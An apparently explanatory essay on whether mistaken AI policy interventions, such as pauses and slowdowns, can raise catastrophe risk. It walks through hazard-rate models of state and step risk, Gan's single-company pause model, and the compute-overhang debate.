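# Whether mistaken interventions in AI development can make outcomes worse than doing nothing

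## What does it mean for an intervention to be worse than doing nothing?

AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Such advanced AI could cure diseases and make the world much richer. It could also cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as the irreversible loss of human control over AI. Governments, companies, charities and campaigners try to influence either the timing of AI development, meaning when advanced AI arrives, or its direction, meaning what kind arrives or who builds it. All of their interventions rest on beliefs about a technology that nobody understands well, and some of those beliefs are bound to be wrong. A mistaken intervention may simply fail and change little, or it may backfire, leaving things worse than if nobody had tried.

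An intervention on timing changes when AI capabilities advance. A slowdown is any measure that makes them advance later than they otherwise would have, and a pause is a slowdown that completely stops the advance of the most capable models for a time. Measures that speed AI up are also interventions on timing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, intervened on timing in November 2026 when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are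 rarely more than a few months apart.

The founding of Anthropic was an intervention on direction. Amodei (2026) reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that built AI carefully could publish safety methods for others to adopt and attract talented people who care about safety, which would push its rivals to match it. The overall risk from AI would then be lower than if the company did not exist. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". An intervention aimed at direction can also shift timing, and judging it requires counting both effects.

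### The baseline

An intervention is worse than doing nothing if it leads to a worse outcome than would have happened without it. In AI, doing nothing means letting companies go on training stronger models and competing with one another. This baseline is easy to confuse with a halt in AI development, which would itself be an enormous intervention.

Doing nothing has dangers of its own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the present race between a handful of companies as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) collects some figures for the risk, which vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe in a worked example where AI development runs at full speed. The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI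 researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, but the spread matters because the baseline risk limits how much a mistake can add to it. A mistake can add at most 25 percentage points to a baseline of 75%, but up to 95 to a baseline of 5%.

The baseline also has benefits, which a slowdown postpones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that AI far beyond human ability might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, rather than a choice between "a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

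Bostrom's untreated patient stands for a world that forgoes superintelligence, so the analogy does not directly fit a pause proposed in 2026, when development is already under way and the question is whether to postpone it. A complete standstill would not be safe either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises earlier studies for assuming that it would be, because if any risky technology already exists, people who stop developing new technology remain exposed to the old.

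Nobody can observe the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. To judge whether Anthropic's existence has made things worse, for example, one has to estimate what everybody else would have done without it, including whether another careful company would have taken its place. The baseline is also different from the best available option. A charity that funds a mildly useful project when it could have funded a much better one has missed an opportunity, but it has still done more good than if it had done nothing.

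The sign of an intervention is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of its size. People often argue about sign and size at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticizes the size of Anthropic's measures by calling them a step in the right direction but not far enough. A critic who thinks that any American delay hands the future to China objects to their sign, and would consider a larger step even worse.

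### Harmful or merely ineffective

Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a proposed measure would cut it to 8% if a certain premise is true, for instance that safety researchers can make good use of a delay. What happens if the premise is false?

If the premise behind the measure is false, the measure may have no effect, leaving the risk at 10%. Adopting it could then lower the risk but not raise it. If it has no other downside, any chance that the premise is true, even one in a thousand, justifies it.

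Now suppose instead that acting on the false premise does damage and the risk rises to 13%. Let *p* be the probability that the premise is true. With the measure in place, the expected risk in percent is

8*p* + 13(1 − *p*) = 13 − 5*p*.

This is below 10 only if *p*, the probability that the premise is true, is greater than 60%. Someone who is 55% confident in the premise should therefore leave the measure alone, even though they think the premise is probably true.

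More generally, if the measure lowers the risk by *g* points when the premise is true and raises it by *h* points when the premise is false, *p* must exceed *h*/(*g* + *h*). This threshold rises quickly with *h*. If a false premise would raise the risk to 28%, the premise must be more than 90% likely to be true. The threshold is higher still if the measure has other drawbacks. When those are as bad as half a percentage point of risk, the premise must be more than 25% likely if a false premise would leave the risk unchanged, and more than 70% likely if a false premise would raise the risk to 13%.

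Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about whether a failed intervention is harmless. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, concludes that slowing AI could do net harm, whereas safety research is "unlikely to backfire". If that is right, doubts about whether safety research works are only reasons to spend the money elsewhere. But if safety research can also raise the risk, say by making dangerous systems easier to sell, the same doubts may be reasons not to do it.

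An intervention can also make outcomes worse by achieving its immediate goal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) opens with a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. Science speeds up, and people become healthier and richer. But the faster pace also brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful new bioweapons, and many people may die who otherwise would not have. The philanthropist was right that the grants would accelerate science, but that is very little evidence about whether their overall effect is good or bad.

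### Kinds of mistake

Since Robert Merton's 1936 article on unanticipated consequences, sociologists have discussed how well-meant actions go wrong. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists the sources Merton identified, including ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interests and basic values, and public predictions. For AI, a coarser division into mistakes about facts, execution and values is enough.

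A mistake about facts is a false belief about how AI works or how it will develop. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on the factual premise that studying current systems will teach researchers how to control future ones. That may well be true, but as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

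An intervention can be carried out badly even when the facts and the aim behind it are sound. Bostrom, who favours a brief pause under many assumptions, warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". In Gan's mathematical model of an AI company, two pauses of the same length can have very different effects on safety research. If the company moves the computing power it had used for building stronger models into safety research, safety knowledge grows at a little over twice the usual rate. If it devotes all its computing power to serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate. These numbers come from illustrative assumptions, but a law that required only a pause would allow either one.

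People can also be mistaken about what is valuable. Bostrom supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 years with it because it would defeat ageing. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching gives these people a longer expected life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. As Bostrom acknowledges, this counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent could accept every number in the calculation and still think the launch deeply wrong. If there is a correct answer in ethics, at least one of these two views will lead people to favour harmful policies without making any factual error, and more experiments on AI systems would not show which one.

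These mistakes are different from bad luck. In the earlier example, a measure takes the risk to 8% if its premise is true and 13% if it is false. A person with good grounds for 90% confidence in the premise should adopt the measure, since the expected risk falls to 8.5%. If the premise turns out to be false, the measure has backfired, but the decision was still a good one on the evidence. A person who adopts it with only 30% confidence has made a bad decision, even if the premise turns out to be true. Likewise, whether supporters of the 2023 pause proposals reasoned badly depends on what they could have known at the time.

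The absence of a catastrophe is especially weak evidence that a measure helped. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8% if the measure helped and 13% if it did not. The world then survives 92 times in 100 in the first case and 87 times in 100 in the second. Someone who started at even odds that the measure helped, and then saw no catastrophe, should raise that probability only to 92/(92 + 87), or about 51%.

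### Risk that builds up over time

So far the risk has been a single percentage, but arguments about speed also depend on when the danger arises. To describe this timing, economists borrow the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, *H*. The earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) graphs the hazard rate against time, so *H* is the area under the curve.

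Cumulative hazard can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. The world has to survive each moment to face the danger of the next, so the chances of survival multiply. The chance of surviving a whole period is *e*^(−*H*), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In an example of Gan's, the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months, so *H* = 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or roughly 11%. The gap between the two numbers widens as the hazard grows. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50%.

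The danger comes in two forms, state hazard and step hazard. *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State hazard builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Asteroids are the standard example from outside technology, since without defences a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. With AI, state hazard comes from having a model of a certain ability in use, because the longer it is used, the more opportunities it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, which some papers call transition risk, comes from moving to a new level, as when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far the technology moves, regardless of how long that takes.

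An example with invented figures shows how this applies to a slowdown. Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step to the next level of AI carries a hazard of 0.2. If developers take ten months over the step, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a 26% probability of catastrophe. If a slowdown stretches the step to twenty months and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 33%, so the slowdown has increased the risk. If safety researchers use the extra ten months to halve the step hazard, the total returns to 0.3 and the slowdown makes no difference. It reduces the risk only if they cut the step hazard by more than half.

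In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Two days later, President Donald Trump rejected the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He described the push for a slowdown as a plot that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The head of the chipmaker Nvidia instead advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (quoted from the *Guardian* in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

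## Can slower technological progress raise the total risk of catastrophe?

There is a serious argument for moving as fast as possible, although it is about technology in general. Trammell, an economist, and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, develop it across several versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2024 version, they call the supposed trade-off between progress and survival "typically illusory". In the December 2025 version, they write that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that could become both richer and safer by speeding up.

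### Passing through danger faster

The basic model represents the level of technology with a single quantity, *A*. It covers all technology at a given time, including the ability to engineer a virus and the ability to make a vaccine against it. The hazard rate, δ(*A*), depends only on *A*, which keeps rising without limit.

Since technology passes through each level only once, one can add up the cumulative hazard level by level instead of year by year. Let *g*(*A*) be the speed of progress at level *A*, meaning how much technology advances per year. The world then spends d*A*/*g*(*A*) years crossing a small stretch d*A*, and the hazard from that stretch is the hazard rate multiplied by those years. Adding up all the stretches still to come gives

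*H* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*g*(*A*) d*A*.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress through any stretch lowers the total risk, solely by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the world must pass through two stages to reach safety. Each takes 40 years at the present speed, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first and 0.5% in the second. Then *H* = 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, which gives a 21% probability of catastrophe. At double the speed, each stage takes 20 years, so *H* falls to 0.12 and the probability to 11%. People in the faster world might well think speeding up was a mistake, because between years 20 and 40 they would face five times the annual danger of the slower world. But they would reach safety by year 40, when the slower world would be just entering its more dangerous stage.

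Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate the size of the benefit in a simulation with a present hazard rate of about 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a small gain for such a large advance.

Cumulative hazard is finite only if the world eventually becomes safer, and does so quickly enough. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, even with a temporary burst of progress. On these assumptions, speeding up either improves the chance of survival or leaves it at zero.

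### Standing still

Stopping technology for good is the worst choice in this model. If technology stays at a level with hazard rate *h*, the chance of surviving *T* years is *e*^(−*hT*), which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows for any *h* above zero. At 0.1% a year, the world has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. Going back to older technology would not help much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world reset to 1924 would largely have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

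2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the newest version, concludes that pausing when danger already exists "merely increases exposure time". This is true within the model, but catastrophe becomes certain there because the standstill never ends. A standstill of *T* years adds only *hT* to the cumulative hazard, where *h* is the annual hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, halting every technology on Earth for two years would add 0.002 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the present hazard rate were ten times higher, the added risk would be about ten times larger but still limited, and a modest improvement in safety during the halt could outweigh it.

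### How wealth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect advanced technology to be safer than today's. In a second model, a society chooses *x*, the share of its potential consumption that it keeps, and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky methods of production or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology, so technology raises the hazard rate and giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that β is greater than α, so a society could always reduce the danger by holding its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

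A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it accepts the risks that come with new technology. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more. A parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1.5, the value in the simulation, if two societies each give up 1% of their consumption and one consumes a hundred times as much as the other, the richer one loses only a tenth as much wellbeing.

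The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, in an upside-down U. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the turning point a "pivot to safety". Faster growth makes that point come sooner. It can also make people more careful before they are richer, because those who expect a better future have more reason to protect it.

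In this model, long-term survival is possible only if the curvature γ is greater than 1. This curvature also matters a great deal in Jones's separate analysis of economic growth and extinction risk from AI, where the risk of extinction carries remarkably little weight when γ is exactly 1.

Even when γ is high enough, the hazard rate falls slowly. In the simulation, it starts falling about 25 years from now, and in the long run it declines by about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. If growth slowed too much, the hazard rate would not fall fast enough to allow survival. With the same parameters, if technology grew only as a power of time, *t*^*k*, survival would require *k* above 5.

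The mechanism also requires societies to spend their wealth sensibly. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries afraid of being conquered may pay for dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result. They think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, but they also cite Shulman and a co-author, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

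### When protection keeps its own schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply a counterexample. The hazard rate is still *A* times *x*, the product of technology and policy, but *x* now shrinks on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The schedule is *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2), so *x* falls to a quarter of its initial value after one period and a ninth after two. This schedule could represent gradual improvements in laws and safety practices.

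Now let technology grow as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, where a higher *k* means faster progress. The hazard rate is then (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2), and for any *k* below 1 the cumulative hazard is

*H* = ∫ (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2) d*t* = 1/(1 − *k*),

with the integral running from the present into the unlimited future.

| Speed of progress, *k* | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standstill) | 1 | 36.8% |
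| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0% |

In this case, a standstill is the safest option in the table, because protection keeps improving while technology does not advance. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 eliminates nearly all of the remaining chance of survival.

The two models disagree because one assumes that protection improves as technology advances, and the other that it improves as time passes. Vaccines and disease monitoring depend on research, so accelerating all technology brings them sooner too. Treaties take years to negotiate and regulators need time to learn from accidents, and faster research may do little to shorten either process. Both kinds of protection exist, so whether accelerating all technology makes the world safer is an empirical question.

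### Danger from the steps themselves

The models so far include only state hazard. Slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner for a January 2025 conference give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of step hazard.

The model includes this by making the annual hazard proportional to *g*^ζ, where *g* is speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

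If ζ is 1, changing the speed of progress does not change the total hazard. Each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and pulling faster does not change the number of pulls. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard. That could happen if a faster pace leaves developers less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total hazard by about 30%.

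With pure step hazard, a society that stops completely avoids the danger of later steps. Taking the same steps at half the speed does not reduce its risk if ζ is 1, and increases it if ζ is lower.

Good policy can also make faster progress safer in this case. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against ten simultaneous biological experiments as effectively as against one, so running them together makes each safer for the same money. In the model with optimal policy, once a society has begun making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is well above 1 for ordinary values of β and γ. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this benefit, since other precautions, such as protective equipment, must be bought separately for each laboratory.

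If both kinds of hazard exist, there may be a best speed. As an illustration, suppose the world has a distance *D* of technology left to cover before it is safe, and moves at a constant speed *g*. State hazard is *s* a year for *D*/*g* years. Step hazard grows with the square of speed, at *cg*² a year for the same number of years. The total is

*H* = *D*(*s*/*g* + *cg*),

which is lowest at *g* = √(*s*/*c*). Below that speed, the world lingers too long in danger, and above it, the steps become too dangerous. The table shows the probability of catastrophe with *D* = 10 and *s* = 0.01, for two values of *c*.

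| Speed | If *c* = 0.01 | If *c* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% |

Halving the speed reduces the risk by six percentage points if *c* is 0.04 and raises it by four if *c* is 0.01. A government could therefore end up with a higher total risk if it slowed progress because it overestimated the danger of each step, or if it refused to slow down because it underestimated that danger.

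According to a passage of the newest version that 2PM reprints, the safest growth rate can be finite when hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

### Will the dangerous period end?

All the arguments for speed depend on the assumption that humanity can reach a safe state. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who worry about extinction believe in what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a period of high risk that gives way to lasting safety if humanity survives it. They think risk is high now because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad replies that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

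The effect of slower progress on total risk depends largely on whether the dangerous period ends, and when. If the risk is 20% per century and the period lasts ten centuries, humanity has an 11% chance of getting through it. If faster progress shortens the period to five centuries, the chance rises to 33%. Faster progress offers no such benefit if the danger never falls.

Thorstad regards the risk Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several doubts about the version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. That version makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most, such as rogue AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology. The later model deals with this by making the hazard rate depend on technology directly. A second doubt, that safety technology can itself be dangerous, is harder to answer. A system that deflects asteroids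 away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model requires the hazard rate to fall as a growing economy spends a larger share of its output on safety, and this may not happen if safety technology often carries such risks. Thorstad also doubts that governments will spend enough, because each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

If Thorstad is right that the risk will stay high, catastrophe is certain eventually, and the speed of progress can affect only when it comes. The average wait is a thousand years at a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, but a hundred years at 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases. Their measure of success, the chance of surviving indefinitely, does not reflect this loss because it is zero at any speed.

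The philosopher Toby Ord examines how much that loss matters in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. Ord imagines moving all progress forward by one year, including progress in science, institutions and values. Whether this would be good overall depends on what eventually ends human history, even though it would make every later year better if life improves over time.

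Suppose a civilisation lasts ten years, with a quality of life of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. Advancing progress by a year removes the first year and makes each later stage arrive a year earlier. If an outside event, such as an asteroid impact, still ends everything on the original date, the civilisation gains a final year at quality 11, and the total rises to 65. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that destroys whoever invents it, the end also comes a year earlier. The total then falls to 54, because the civilisation loses its first year without gaining another at the end.

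Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. In the example, advancing progress gains 10 if the ending comes from outside and loses 1 otherwise, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of an outside ending is more than one in eleven. The gain is so much larger than the loss because the last years are much better than the first. Ord mainly objects to the common assumption that progress continues forever, under which a better year always replaces the one that people skip.

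### What this means for AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the basic result applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate accelerates in perfect balance. It therefore does not cover a proposal to slow AI while vaccine research, diplomacy and most other work continue. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

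Some readers have applied the result to AI anyway. *AI acceleration*, an article about the 2024 version in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, ends by warning that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". The counterexample is a better guide to AI on its own, if *A* is the capability of AI systems and *x* is the protections against them. To the extent that the protections improve independently of AI, slowing AI gives them time to catch up. But AI can also help researchers develop vaccines or find flaws in software, and a slowdown would delay that help.

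The Kuznets curve also offers little reassurance about AI, because a hazard rate that takes more than a century to halve is not much help if the dangerous transition happens within a few years. The model does not support rapid, unregulated AI development either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to reduce risk partly because richer societies will regulate dangerous technologies more strictly, so preventing that regulation would remove much of the benefit.

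The case against a slowdown is stronger if the AI systems already in use are dangerous. Two extra years at a risk of 0.1% a year add 0.002 to the cumulative hazard. At the 1% a month used in the earlier examples, they add 0.24, or 120 times as much.

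## When does pausing AI lower risk, and when does it raise it?

Slowing AI lets protections catch up only if somebody uses the extra time to improve them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, bases a model of a single leading AI company on this condition. Gan treats state and step hazard much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, but the model covers about eighteen months of rapid progress in AI alone, while theirs covers all technology over centuries.

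### One company and its chips

The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

At full speed, the company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research, which makes the models stronger, and 5% for safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast later, and the company covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

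Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects against every later model as well as the current one. The hazard rate at any moment is

(*h* + *kg*) *e*^(−*S*),

where *h* is the current model's state hazard, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and *g* is the speed of progress. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard rate. State and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and both rise steeply as the models get stronger, so three quarters of the total danger comes in those last three months. The model assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months do.

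### When a month of waiting pays

During a pause, step hazard stops and state hazard continues, while safety researchers learn things that will make every later stage less dangerous. Let *w* be the monthly hazard of standing still, *A* the cumulative hazard still to come if development continues, and *m* the monthly rate at which safety research reduces it. A short pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if

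*mA* > *w*.

The left side is the future danger that a month of research removes, and the right side is the danger that a month of waiting adds. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) already weighed safety progress against accumulating danger in a similar way.

Suppose the company pauses for twelve months at the very beginning, keeping 5% of its computing power on safety. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. In Gan's scenario *m* is 0.086, so each month of safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months leaves *e*^(−12 × 0.086), or about 36%, of the later hazard, reducing it to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018 of hazard, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The total is 0.511, so the probability of catastrophe falls to 1 − *e*^(−0.511), or 40%.

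Both numbers in this fall from 75% to 40% are inputs to the model, so the fall is not evidence about the effect of pauses. The AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example", and its 40% described a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a twelve-month pause and chose the value of *m* that reproduces 40%. The model is useful for working out what those numbers imply about other pauses.

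As models get stronger, pausing at the current level becomes more dangerous and less future hazard is left to remove. The table applies the same formulas to pauses that start at four different times. The last column is *w*/*A*, the learning rate that safety research must exceed for a short pause to lower risk.

| Start of pause | Hazard still to come, *A* | Monthly hazard of standing still, *w* | Learning rate needed |
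|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 0.276 |

At the start, a pause would lower risk even if safety research were fifty times less productive than assumed. At the assumed learning rate of 0.086, pausing stops lowering risk at month 15.9. By then the remaining hazard has fallen by only a third, but standing still is more than thirty times as dangerous as at the start. At month 17, a pause would not lower risk even if the company put all its chips into safety research, because diminishing returns would limit the learning rate to 0.236. A three-month pause begun then, with the usual 5% of chips for safety research, would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 82%.

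The date when pausing stops lowering risk also depends on what the company does with the computing power it had used to build stronger models. If all the computing power goes to customers, that date is month 14.8. If the share freed by the pause goes to safety researchers, the date is month 16.7, and a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk to 15% instead of 40%.

These results favour pausing early. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety work. Gan tests the case for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive as the models improve, starting at once is still best. If half of what researchers learn from the first model is useless for the last one, the best start moves to month 2.1, with almost no gain. Waiting is worthwhile only if both are true. The best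 start is then month 9.2, which lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. Late delays look better if the danger continues after the 18 months, because knowledge gained near the end would then be useful for much longer.

### If safety research achieves nothing

If *m* is zero and development resumes at its old pace after a pause, the pause can only add danger. Gan analyzes several measures in this worst case. Two of them, from the AI Futures Project's list of proposals, slow AI down without stopping it. One reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. The other lets a company use only older models to help with its AI research.

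The table shows how much each measure changes the 75% probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. The first four measures each delay AI by up to a year, roughly the time the closest rival country would need to catch up. The model doesn't include the rival's decisions.

| Measure | Safety research works as assumed | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | +5.4 |
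| 12-month pause from month 1.5, freed computing power to safety | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause from month 10, all computing power to customers | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Only models at least 21 months old for AI research | −6.8 | +16.8 |
| More computing power for safety, taken from customers, with no slowdown | −29.1 | 0 |

The minimum shares leave only 7.7% of computing power for capability research, so the company takes 30 months instead of 18. The extra months add state hazard and leave step hazard unchanged. Restricting researchers to older models adds more risk because it slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. Taking computing power from customers without slowing progress is the only measure in the table that can fail without changing the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the measure only wastes the computing power.

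The two pauses lower the risk even when nobody learns anything, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. After a year it has four times the computing power and can do capability research twice as fast, so a company that pauses for twelve months at the start finishes only 5.2 months late. The year spent waiting with its safest model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but spending less time with the dangerous models subtracts 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points.

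The amount saved by hurrying changes little with the starting date, but waiting becomes more dangerous the later a pause begins. The two effects cancel out for a twelve-month pause that begins at month 12.8. Starting any later raises the risk, by 7.7 points if the pause begins at month 15. The later cut-off of 15.9 months applies when safety research works as assumed and the company does not speed up after the pause.

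A measure can also backfire when safety research is merely weaker than expected. Gan considers capping the whole industry's monthly hazard at about 5%, which forces companies to slow down whenever they would exceed it. If safety research is half as productive as assumed and the risk at full speed is still 75%, this cap raises the risk to 82%. Companies have to go so slowly that the lower monthly hazard adds up to a larger total risk over the many extra months. But weaker safety research might also make full speed more dangerous. If it raises the risk at full speed to 94%, the same cap lowers the risk to 88%. So even someone who knew exactly how productive safety research was could be wrong about whether the cap helps if they misjudged the risk at full speed.

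### Compute overhang

In this model, the growing stock of chips makes an early pause safer, but many opponents of a pause consider that growth the main danger. They worry that computing power will accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden advance when the pause ends, a problem known as compute overhang.

Scott Alexander sets out the argument that a pause could raise risk in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because chips get better and cheaper. A ban on training the largest models would slightly slow progress on algorithms and would not slow progress on chips. When the ban ended, companies would rush to use all the accumulated improvements, and AI would advance "in one giant jump". With gradual progress, developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones. A sudden jump could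 leave them with a system far more powerful than anything they had studied.

The jump in training scale after a pause could be very large. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2023 post, estimates that after a three-year pause the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power, better algorithms would make that computing power 64 times as effective, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much. Combined, these factors would make the largest training run effectively about 32,000 times bigger than before the pause.

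The post itself argues that companies could not catch up quickly after a pause. Investment in chips, factories and research would have fallen and fewer people would have entered the field, so companies would need time to rebuild. Even a real overhang does harm only if companies then move through the dangerous stages faster than they would have without a pause. If those stages would have taken two years without a pause and also take two years after one, safety researchers lose no time.

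How much investment would fall depends on the kind of pause. Commenters on the post point out that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and for running existing AI models, so a ban on large training runs alone would leave much of the demand in place. Their point applies strongly to the pauses under discussion in 2026. Under the simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project, companies would devote all their computing power to customers, who would keep paying for it, so the companies would have both the money and the motive to buy more chips.

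According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), AI capabilities would jump only if the restriction ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and if companies could then catch up with where they would have been. They probably could not catch up completely, because a huge training run goes better for a company that has recently done one a tenth of the size. Raising the limit gradually would also prevent much of the jump.

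History offers little support for the overhang argument. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), a study by the same group, searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause imposed from outside and then a rapid catch-up. The closest case is the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. When somebody put one in a record-breaking car in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they never quite returned to the old trend. The study suggests that governments seldom lift bans completely and that investors and skilled workers leave in the meantime. But the lack of examples is weak evidence, because governments have hardly ever paused an important technology whose main ingredient was improving as fast as AI chips are.

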